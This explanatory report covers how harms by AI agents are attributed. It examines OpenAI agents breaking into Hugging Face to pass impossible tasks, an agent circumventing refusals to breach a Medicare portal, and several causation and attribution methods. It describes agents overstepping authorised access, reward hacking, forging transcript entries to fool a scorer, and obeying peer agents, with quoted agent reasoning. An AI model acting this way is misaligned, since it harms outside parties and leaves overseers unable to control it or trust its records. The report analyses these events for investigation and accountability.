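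OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. That explanation fits the 89 agents that mentioned solutions, and perhaps PHASEONE10841's original interest in the restricted dataset. It fits less well with the hundreds that joined later, many of which were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The motive matters for prevention because securing the answers would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but would do little about one that has the answer and is trying to find out who will check its work.

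The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented the check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the flags they had calculated. They had little chance to discover this, because an agent's run normally ended once it submitted.

The agents' stated reasons may not be what drove them, just as Kimi K2.5's account of why it had warned the investors was a poor guide to its motive. A better test would be to guarantee the result the agents seemed to want, by telling them that any correct flag counts however they obtained it, and see whether they still attack outsiders. If they simply hand in the flag, the grade was probably the reason. Nobody could run this test on the main model, which produced about 95% of the agents in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced the rest, was still available, but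 its behaviour would be only a rough guide to the main model's.

### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

The transcripts suggest that the models considered their actions to be cheating, although Fortune said in July that they might not have. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another reasoned that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on.

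Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task, though they ran this search on only 10 to 30 transcripts. In the UK institute's test, by contrast, the agent had misread a clue about its target. The Hugging Face agents were mistaken about the scorer, but there is little sign that they were mistaken about whose machines they were breaking into.

The investigators concluded that ethical concerns limited what the agents did, but only rarely. One agent recognised the uploads to Hugging Face as malicious and decided not to take part. Another had the power to delete Hugging Face's running machines and left them alone, but it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, 38148c, the agent that had found the credentials and the first way in, vetoed the idea because it would amount to tricking a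 real person.

The agents also rarely tried to hide their actions from people. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks and the scorer, but their clearest attempts to mislead a human were small, such as giving a malicious code change a bland description. This is some evidence against a hidden long-term aim, because an agent with one would have more reason to worry about human readers than about a grading program. It can't rule out such an aim, because the search relied on AI readers that might have missed subtle deception.

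### Was the passing grade an aim of their own?

Like cheating on an exam, the attack raises the question of whether the testers had asked for a pass or for a true measure of ability. The threat of failure in the instructions suggests that they had asked for a pass, and that the attack was an unapproved way to get one. But many agents knew that their task was impossible and still aimed for a pass, so they can't have thought that passing would show the testers anything true. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

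OpenAI explains the attack as reward hacking. In training, a model is rewarded when it appears to have completed a task, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the site had no function for that, so the agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. OpenAI reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on.

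No person told the agents to value a score for its own sake, but OpenAI's rewards seem to have taught them to. Valuing scores in this way would count as the agents' own aim, even though the developer's training caused it. But nobody has reported testing whether the main model pursues scores that a user has said don't matter, so the safer finding is still that the agents used unapproved means to get the grade.

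The agents' willingness to help one another is a better candidate for an aim of their own. Their instructions did not ask for it, and it often did nothing for the helper's own task. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. One coordinating agent told a volunteer to go ahead only if the volunteer would "accept permadeath". Many volunteers thought they were already poisoned and had little to lose. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Other agents put their own task first. One that had invented one of these experiments dropped out minutes before submitting because the risk was too high. But the investigators did not notice agents benefiting from the board without contributing.

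OpenAI thinks this behaviour came from training too. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and in rare cases agents had learned to improvise other channels when they lacked it. During the training run OpenAI examined, unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the table cited helping others as a reason to join the attack, so helping others was probably a contributing motive and not the main one for most.

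### Orders from other agents

A quarter of the agents in the same sample said they had joined because another agent had given them a job or because of a division of labour. Much of the organising came from a successor to PHASEONE10841 with the same task and a larger budget. This agent appears in the published report as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of the name removed. It sent hundreds of assignments, mostly for the projects to fool the scorer, and the recipients passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents investigators picked at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with PHASEONE[big].

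Some agents treated these messages as binding. One agent, hesitating over an experiment that would end its own run, reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Another found powerful credentials, noted that no agent on the board had called a halt, and concluded that it was free to try them. Agents were taking permission from the board, although nobody with authority had approved anything. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training in teamwork might explain why agents took such messages as instructions, but the terms of the investigation did not let the investigators pursue this.

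An order from one agent to another resembles a prompt injection because the sender has no right to give orders. But the sender is not an outside attacker, and is usually a copy of the same model, working for the same operator on the same kind of task. The American agencies' October definition mentions only operators and adversaries as sources of instruction, and a fellow agent doesn't clearly fit either group. The more sensible reading is that the attack was uninstructed, because otherwise an operator could describe any harm by a group of its agents as instructed if one had told the others to do it.

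Orders help explain why so many agents joined so quickly, but not why the attack began. 38148c probably looked for credentials because another agent had assigned it the search, and that assignment traced back to PHASEONE10841's request. The chain of orders ends there, with an agent reasoning about how to pass an impossible task.

Names on the board did not reliably show who had given an order. On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered something. A few agents then began signing messages cryptographically. Matching signatures show that two messages have the same author, but not who that author is. The investigators didn't have to rely on names because they could look for each message in the transcripts.

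### Falsified entries in the transcripts

The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they put a lot of work into falsifying them, with limited success. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those the investigators had, contain entries that record a different command from the one the agent ran, or show output that the recorded command did not produce. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST".

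All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no agent use the technique to hide part of the attack. They can't rule out subtler cases, since a good forgery would be hard to spot. Their search also missed some falsification they knew about, including PHASEONE10841's own, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. The investigators found none that succeeded by 13 July, but agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems over the following week, which could have given them new ways to do it.

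OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means different logs or only attempts made during training.

This weakens the case for trusting the record of actions above the others when attributing harm, although an examiner of an OpenClaw installation would reasonably do so. An agent that can interfere with the software that writes the record can also affect the record, and it would have most reason to change the entry that matters most. An investigator with a single transcript doesn't know in advance whether it is one of the 7%.

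Investigators can guard against falsified transcripts by comparing them with records the agent could not reach. Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion, and OpenAI's security monitoring had raised alerts independently of the transcripts. The transcript also included the preparations for each falsified entry, so a reader could tell that later entries might be unreliable. Investigators were also lucky that the agents generally did not alter their chains of thought, which described the falsification openly. They did not know why the agents left this reasoning intact, since a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. If a developer keeps only a summary of the reasoning, an examiner might have only the false entry.

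### The terms of the inquiry

OpenAI set the period for the outside inquiry at 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, the week from which nearly all the transcripts came. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

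All three omissions bear on motive. If the agents had behaved the same way in unrelated tasks since May, an ingrained habit would explain their behavior better than the pressure of an impossible test. OpenAI's report contains some evidence that they had, but the outside investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts, which a later check showed contained only about a quarter to a third of the messages about the attack. They had asked for a broader set early in August, but OpenAI at first preferred to proceed without it to save time. It supplied about 1,200 transcripts in mid-August. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified entries, and they had two days to work on the full set.

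That set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the board during the week of the attack. Most transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and some end early. The agents sometimes communicated outside the board. These gaps are too small to change the broad picture of motive, but they could hide what a particular agent did at a given moment. The investigators also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and those agents made mistakes.

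OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published report, which paraphrases many of the rest. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to trust them on this, but the arrangement at least let the researchers object in public.

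Critics thought the inquiry's terms were too narrow. One was Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, which took part in the inquiry. In a New York Times article that The Indian Express republished, he said the inquiry had covered only a small part of what happened and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, argued that outsiders manage to inspect nuclear and aviation systems even though those industries also have trade secrets.

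The investigators had anticipated some of this. They wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their conclusions. They said they had taken no payment but had accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, and they praised the company for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. Cotra said their view of the incident had "changed in big ways" over the six days they spent in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI's spokesperson said the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to support future investigations better.

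The report contains several findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, including that the agents knew the attack was out of bounds and that some had falsified their records. It is still fair to worry about researchers who depend on a company's goodwill for their next inquiry. The limits on scope are a bigger problem than any softened language, because readers can allow for a tactful tone but can't recover evidence the investigators never saw. OpenAI's claim that training produced the motive is plausible and fits the transcripts, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the training records behind it.

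## How is a harm with several causes attributed?

Impossible tasks, a weak response to early warnings and habits from training may all have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Investigators who find several causes still have to decide how much each one mattered. A smaller break-in by another OpenAI agent three weeks earlier is easier to analyze because it involved one agent, one target and a few failures.

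### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and offers researchers aggregate figures through a statistics portal. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental, internal-only model on research questions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

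Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 am Australian time on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare portal and found it could run commands on the server through the public reporting interface, without an account or password. It then read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files, and wrote a small test file to the server.

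OpenAI's accounts of what the agent took have changed. In an email to Services Australia on 10 September, the company said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In a statement on 28 September, quoted by IT-Online, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Both times, it said there was no evidence that the agent saw patient records. The later account deserves more weight because it goes against the company's interest. But a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September had already repeated the earlier assurance about credentials, so the operator's claim was in the official record before the company revised it.

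Nobody seems to have wanted the break-in. OpenAI says the model was still looking for the spending figure when it read the portal's source code. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that agents could be used "in an accidental way, which is what happened here", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. "Accidental" is a fair description of OpenAI's part but a poor one of the agent's, since getting around a refusal takes several deliberate steps. The best-fitting finding is that the agent used unapproved means, in a setup that made them easy to use.

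### Removing one cause at a time

The usual legal test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened "but for" that factor. The table shows the results of this test for the break-in.

| Contributing factor | Would the agent have broken in without it? |
|---|---|
| The research question | Almost certainly not |
| The agent's decision to go around the refusal | No |
| Live internet access during the run | No |
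| The flaw in the portal | No |
| Fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have | Perhaps not |
| No monitoring that would alert OpenAI's staff | Perhaps, since the alert might have come too late |
| Services Australia's failure to notice | Yes, this came afterwards |
| OpenAI's late warning | Yes, this came afterwards |

OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in these research environments, so models there now read stored copies of web pages. The same change in June would have prevented the break-in whatever the agent decided to do. The effect of the missing safeguards is harder to estimate. The safeguards OpenAI's customers get seemed to work well in the company's later hacking test, but models may behave differently when given a research question.

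OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged its team for urgent review. It was late morning in San Francisco, so someone would probably have been awake to respond. But the agent might already have been inside by the time anyone read the alert, in which case monitoring would have limited what the agent read but not prevented the entry.

The last two factors did not cause the break-in, but they left the portal open to anyone else who found the flaw, which was a separate harm. Services Australia took the portal offline 88 days after the agent got in. Nobody documented the incident for the first 54 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, then took 29 days to email an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia took another five days to read the email, confirm the flaw and shut the portal. Kwon told the committee that the company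 had wanted to understand the facts first and should have given notice much sooner.

OpenAI was therefore responsible for 29 of the 34 days after it learned of the breach. The first 54 days are harder to divide. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the email, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why its own systems had missed it. Both failures pass the but-for test, because the portal would have closed sooner if either organisation had been watching properly.

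The answers also depend on how investigators describe the harm. The agent could not have entered this portal without the flaw. But it had already tried another agency and might have moved on to a third, so fixing the flaw might only have changed which organisation was harmed. This is more plausible because OpenAI disclosed that, at other Australian sites, its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system and had tried to get past the Institute's access controls.

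Finally, under the but-for test, the research question and the agent's decision count equally as causes, since the break-in required both. Yet asking about spending on skin medicines is ordinary, and nobody would blame the person who asked. Investigators can use the test to list causes, but they need something else to rank them.

### When either of two causes would have been enough

The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose the agent that deleted the customer database could have reached it in two ways. One administrator had given the agent's account the right to delete shared data, and another had left a powerful password in a folder the agent could read. Either was enough to delete the database, and without one the agent would have used the other. Under the but-for test, neither administrator's action caused the deletion, and each administrator can correctly say that the company would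 have lost the database anyway.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, offered a definition of causation that handles such cases in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). It concerns "actual causation", meaning what caused one particular event. The investigator first writes down a model of how the event depends on the relevant factors. For the database, let *A* = 1 if the agent issues the command, let *P*₁ = 1 and *P*₂ = 1 if the two permissions are in place, and let *D* = 1 if the company loses the database. Then

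*D* = 1 if *A* = 1 and at least one of *P*₁ and *P*₂ is 1.

Put simply, Halpern and Pearl let the investigator change some other factors before applying the but-for test. If the agent had lacked the second permission, it could have deleted the database only through the first, so removing the first would have saved the database. The first permission is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second.

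With enough imagined changes, almost anything could be made to look decisive, so the definition requires that the harm still occur when the investigator puts the suspected cause back, even if any of the other facts along the way are also returned to their real values. A cause also can't include surplus parts. For example, "the first permission and the office's blue carpet" is not a cause, because the permission is enough without the carpet. Halpern's later version lets investigators hold other factors only at their real values. Under that version, the two permissions together form one cause and each is part of it, so both administrators are still implicated.

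### Scoring each cause

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this definition into a score in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). The degree of responsibility of a cause is

1/(*k* + 1),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause becomes decisive. Something that isn't a cause scores 0. They illustrate it with an election between two candidates and eleven voters. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive already, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. If it is 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could change the result, so each scores 1/6.

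For the database, the scores are as follows.

| Cause | Changes needed first | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's command | None | 1 |
| The first permission | Withdraw the second | 1/2 |
| The second permission | Withdraw the first | 1/2 |

These numbers measure how close each cause came to deciding the outcome alone. They add up to 2, so they are not shares of the blame, and a court could not use them directly to divide the damages.

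The scores also change with the evidence. Suppose the log shows that the agent used the first permission and never the password, and the investigator adds that route to the model. If the investigator holds fixed the fact that the agent never used the password, the deletion depends on the first permission with no other changes, so that permission now scores 1 and the second scores 0. The safeguard rules out the second permission because the database survives when the investigator removes the first permission and then restores the fact that the agent never used the password. Without that last step, the second permission would look decisive. The company should still delete the password, because it could enable another mistake.

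A careless operator can lower the score of each lapse by adding more lapses. If any one of ten permissions would have been enough on its own, each scores 1/10. If one administrator granted all ten, it makes sense to treat them as a single policy, which scores 1. The investigator has to decide what counts as a single factor, and an interested party could make that choice in its own favour.

Two missing safeguards can score differently from two careless permissions. If either cutting off live access or preventing models from going around refusals would have stopped the Medicare break-in, then the absence of each was decisive and scores 1. Two careless permissions score 1/2 each if either alone would have been enough for the harm to happen. The score is therefore useful when causes are redundant, but it doesn't rank the four factors that clearly passed the but-for test for the portal, because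 they all score 1.

### Knowledge, intent and duty

The departing sales manager who lied to the agent and the analyst who typed a vague request would both score 1, because the deletion would not have happened without what each of them typed. They differ in what they knew and wanted, which the score does not measure.

Chockler and Halpern account for what a person knew with a second number, the degree of blame. It is the average of the responsibility scores across all the situations the person thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose an administrator gives the agent a permission, thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent will ever issue a destructive command, and knows of no other route to the database. The permission would score 1 in that 2% of cases and 0 in the rest, so the degree of blame is 0.02. A second administrator has watched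 the agent ignore instructions and puts the chance at 50%, but knows that another permission would let the command through anyway. The permission would then score 1/2 in that 50% of cases, so the degree of blame is 0.25.

The first administrator may not have thought about it, and a measure that lowers a person's blame because of their ignorance is a poor guide to fault. Investigators can instead use the probabilities a careful administrator would have assigned. This requires asking what a competent person would have done, which also helps them judge whether instructions were at fault.

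Neither number reflects intent. If two people foresee the same chance of harm, they get the same scores even if only one of them hopes for it. Intent usually matters a great deal in criminal law, which is one reason the Medicare case is awkward for prosecutors. Listing the causes of the break-in doesn't identify a person who meant to enter the portal without permission. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that a government task force would consider whether anyone had committed an offence and whether the law suits such cases.

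The scores also leave out duty. A hobbyist who noticed the portal's flaw in May and told nobody could have prevented the break-in, and so could the agency that ran the portal. In a model that included both, each failure to act would score 1. People hold the agency accountable because protecting the portal was its job, and OpenAI because it chose to run an experimental model on the open internet.

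### How people divide cause and blame

Judges and jurors don't calculate these scores, and legal causation often relies on common sense. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments on how people assign cause when an AI does the harm. Participants in the UK and the US read a short story about stolen money, then rated each party from 0 to 100 for how far it had caused the losses, how much it was to blame, and how well it could have foreseen them. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

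In the first study, 50 people read that a user had told an AI to make money and that the AI had done so by hacking bank accounts. They rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. They also thought the AI was better able to foresee the result, rating it 68 and the user 38. They put the chance that the losses would have happened at 16 without the AI and 38 without the user. In their written explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy, and 18% mentioned that a norm was broken.

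The second study varied how much the AI decided for itself. The third swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The fifth described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The table gives average ratings, and where there are two, the planner's comes first.

| Study and participants | Story | Cause: person | Cause: AI | Blame: person | Blame: AI |
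|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (50) | Person says "make money", AI decides to hack | 42 | 80 | 45 | 78 |
| 2 (54) | Person orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| 2 (56) | Person says "make money", AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| 2 (52) | AI decides to seek power and hacks to get money | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| 3 (78) | AI orders the hacking, person does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| 3 (82) | AI says "make money", person decides to hack | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |
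| 5 (80) | Person orders the hacking, AI in two parts | 89 | 52 and 57 | 93 | 48 and 50 |
| 5 (80) | Person says "make money", AI in two parts | 25 | 69 and 78 | 28 | 70 and 79 |

The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. In one story, 81 people read that the user ordered the hacking and that the developer had released the AI despite tests showing it could attack banks. They rated the developer 78 as a cause and the AI 54. They rated the user somewhat higher than the developer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other 78 people read that the user had only asked for money and left the AI unsupervised, and that the developer had skipped the safety tests. They rated the AI 73 and the developer slightly higher, but this difference was not significant either.

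People's judgments of cause differed from the but-for test. When the user ordered the hacking in the second study, participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without the user (24) and without the AI (22). They still rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause and almost 40 points higher for blame. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little freedom to refuse. People usually favor the cause closest to the harm, but they seem not to when that cause is a machine following orders.

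Participants judged an AI that chose an illegal way to earn money for its user almost the same as one that had decided to seek power for itself. The first scored 80 for cause and 74 for blame, and the second scored 78 and 73. One possible explanation is that the AI decided to rob banks in both stories, and participants found that bad enough to judge both harshly. Investigators work hard to tell these two cases apart, and the difference matters much more to a developer deciding whether a model is safe to keep selling than it did to participants.

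The role swap suggests that people hold humans to a higher standard. A person who was told only to make money and chose to hack scored 94 for blame, while an AI that did the same scored 74. The swap also suggests that people blame someone for giving an AI a harmless but open-ended goal. A user who only asked an AI to make money scored about 50, while an AI that made the same request of a person scored 26.

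Describing the same events differently also changed the result. The user who asked for money scored 51 as a cause when the AI was described as one system, but 25 for the same actions when it was described as two parts. Adding the developer also significantly reduced the user's score but hardly affected the AI's. A lawyer defending the user would therefore want to name every component and company involved. Comparisons between the studies need some caution, because each recruited its participants separately and those in the second study were younger on average (about 38) than those in the fifth (about 45). The paper also gives 159 as the number of people recruited for the second study, but its group sizes add up to 162.

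A more important limit is that participants knew exactly who had decided what in the stories, whereas real jurors would hear competing accounts and perhaps see an incomplete transcript. The studies also used a single kind of crime and measured opinions rather than verdicts, and Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that the findings may not hold in other contexts or countries.

The Medicare case most resembles the stories in which the request was harmless and the AI chose an illegal method. OpenAI was both the developer and the user, so a jury could not shift blame from one to the other. Ratings of about 80 for the AI would do little to help a company that had trained it, given it the task and connected it to the internet.

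### When a defendant can't blame the AI

Some laws make the division between a person and an AI matter less. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, people and companies sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the company that lost its customer database sued the agent's developer in California, the developer could not use the autonomy defence, but it could argue that the two administrators had left the database exposed. The court could therefore hold the developer liable without first deciding whether the agent had an aim of its own or had taken a forbidden shortcut. It would still need to know what each party could have foreseen, and the transcript would be important evidence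 of that. The law also doesn't help identify the person behind an anonymous agent, so it would not have given Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, anyone to sue.

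## Can attribution be reliable across thousands of incidents?

Investigators of a single incident can read the transcript closely, interview the people involved and rerun the agent. Nobody could do all this for thousands of incidents a year. Even in one case, the Hugging Face attack, the records were far too long for people to read.

### What one careful inquiry cost

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They used an estimated $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI gave them for free. That is about $300 for each of their roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). By the last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times their original limit, and nine of its researchers had answered their questions in some depth. An outsider investigating an ordinary incident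 couldn't count on any of this access or support.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often dividing it among sub-agents. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators picked passages to check by hand. Checking was hard because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without its context. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also made mistakes. Until their third visit, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was an agent's name, usually belonging to the one that coordinated much of the work.

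The AI analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-looking description. One analyst's summary of the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the episode and said the summary may have made it sound too worrying, because the other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the code's owner might have too.

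Across thousands of incidents, analysts' bias toward innocent explanations distorts the totals more than an occasional missed file does. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but this bias always pushes the same way, so the totals will understate how often agents knowingly did wrong.

The investigators also couldn't rule out deception by the analysts, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran both the analysts and some of the attacking agents. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught any. Having another company's model read some of the confidential transcripts would reduce this risk, if the developer were willing to let them out of its control.

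The counts also depended on definitions. Wijk and colleagues report that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some of their earlier estimates were around 50%, but those used looser criteria and included other ways of tampering with the scorer.

They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that they could not have done the inquiry in the time they had without the analysts. Most incidents involve far fewer agents and should take much less work. Someone still has to find the transcript entry that led to the harm, and researchers have been trying to automate that step.

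### Scoring each part of a transcript

The simplest method, leave-one-out scoring, is a cheap relative of the rerun. The investigator splits the transcript into parts, such as the user's request, each tool call with its result, and each note from memory. A language model then calculates how likely the harmful act was, given everything that came before it. The investigator removes one part, calls it *c*, and has the model calculate again:

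score(*c*) = log *p*(act | whole transcript) − log *p*(act | transcript without *c*)

Suppose the model gives the command that deleted the customer database a 60% chance given the whole transcript, and a 3% chance when the complaint containing the stranger's planted order is removed. The complaint then scores log(60/3), or about 3.0. If removing the clerk's request for a summary instead lowers the chance only to 55%, that request scores about 0.09, so the complaint ranks first.

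In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a version that averages the score over the tokens of the act, so that long commands don't score higher merely for being long. They also tested incremental scoring, which feeds the model the transcript one part at a time and credits each part with the resulting rise in the act's likelihood.

Leave-one-out scoring, like the but-for test, can miss a cause that appears twice. If the stranger's order appears both in the complaint and in a memory note, removing either leaves the other in place, and both score close to zero. Removing parts in pairs would catch this, but a transcript with 97 parts has 4,656 pairs to test.

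### How often automated tracing finds the cause

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark built from logs of failed tasks in 127 systems where several AI agents worked together. Each log is marked with the agent and the step responsible for the failure. The best attribution method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

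Chen and colleagues assembled 1,351 transcripts from three existing sets of agent tests. The agent did something unsafe in 532 of them, refused to do so in 410, and carried out the user's task in 409. Each transcript has one part marked as the primary cause. The table shows how often each method ranked that part first.

| What the agent did | Leave-one-out | Incremental |
|---|---|---|
| Something unsafe | 54.1% | 34.1% |
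| Refused | 69.7% | 15.4% |
| The user's task | 37.2% | 62.1% |
| All transcripts | 53.7% | 36.9% |

An investigator of a harm would choose leave-one-out scoring, which finds the cause of an unsafe act slightly more than half the time on average. It ranked the cause first in 85.2% of cases when the cause came immediately before the unsafe act, but in only 36.8% when anything came between them. The rate was also low, at 32.5%, for unsafe acts from the most realistic of the three test sets, where agents used real tools on a working system.

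For some unsafe acts, Chen and colleagues also marked the steps that helped to bring them about. In one example, a user builds up a pretext over several messages and then gives the instruction that is the primary cause, and the agent obtains credentials. They call steps like the pretext the attack chain, and the agent's steps towards the act the execution chain. Leave-one-out scoring placed 64 to 90% of the execution steps among its top three candidates, depending on the test set, but only 21 to 29% of the attack steps. It was therefore much better at finding how the agent carried out the harm than at finding how someone had set it up, which is what an investigator of malicious use most needs to know.

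These transcripts are also short compared with real ones. They average 7 to 22 parts, depending on the set, and the longest has 97. A method that often fails when a few steps separate cause and effect would probably do worse on the Hugging Face transcripts. The labels are uncertain too, because AI models helped write them and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some transcripts have more than one plausible explanation.

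#### Asking a narrower question

One reason for disagreement over causes is that an action can have several aspects, each with its own source. In *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it cancelled, while the customer's first message explains which booking it chose. Their method therefore takes a question as well as a transcript. For the deleted database, asking "What made the agent delete anything?" might lead to the analyst's request, while asking "Where did it get the name of this database?" might lead to a note in memory.

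The method also works when investigators can't get at the model that acted, which is usual for models that companies sell only as an online service. Small, freely available models stand in for it. For each question the program writes an alternative to what the agent did, such as proceeding without choosing a particular database. It then measures how strongly each token in the transcript pushes the stand-in towards the real action and away from the alternative. Each token *i* gets the weight

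*w*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × exp(*R*ᵢ/*τ*)

where *a*ᵢ is the strength of that push, *R*ᵢ measures how closely the token's meaning matches the question, and *τ* sets the balance between the two. Adding up the weights within each part of the transcript, with a correction for length, gives a ranking. Three stand-ins each produce one. If they agree on the top suspect, the program accepts it, and if not, a small language model chooses among the leading candidates.

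Liu and colleagues tested the new method on 1,041 questions from a set of 1,396, and it found the right source 64.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading the whole transcript and answering directly, scored 60.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 57.1%. The new method and Claude each recovered exactly the right intermediate steps only about 30% of the time. On the hand-crafted part of Who&When, the new method found the failed step in 15.5% of cases, against 8.8% for the best earlier method in the comparison. On the algorithm-generated part, it scored 23.8%, against 16.6% for the best earlier method and 19.1% for random guessing.

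A method that is right two times in three could help an investigator decide where to start reading, but it can't settle cases unsupervised, since it would misidentify the source in more than 3,000 of 10,000 incidents.

In both 2026 benchmarks, every question has exactly one correct source in the record and "none of these" is not an allowed answer, so a program built to do well on them will always name a source. OpenAI traces the Hugging Face agents' pursuit of a passing grade to training, which does not appear in any transcript of the attack. Tracing software would instead name something in the transcript, perhaps the impossible task or another agent's message. It would also miss the departing sales manager's lie. Liu and colleagues write that their results describe evidence in the visible history and do not establish what happened inside the model or assign responsibility.

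### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose someone nevertheless builds a classifier, a program that reads incident records to flag those in which the agent pursued an aim of its own. To use invented numbers, say that 200 of 10,000 incidents stem from an agent's own aims, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Own aim | Other causes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
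| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags (27%) are right. The classifier is fairly accurate, but incidents with other causes outnumber the real cases 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the real cases do. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 1% of the incidents with other causes, there would still be 98 wrong flags, and 65% of all flags would be right. A developer who withdrew a model because of one flag would still be acting on a wrong flag about one time in three.

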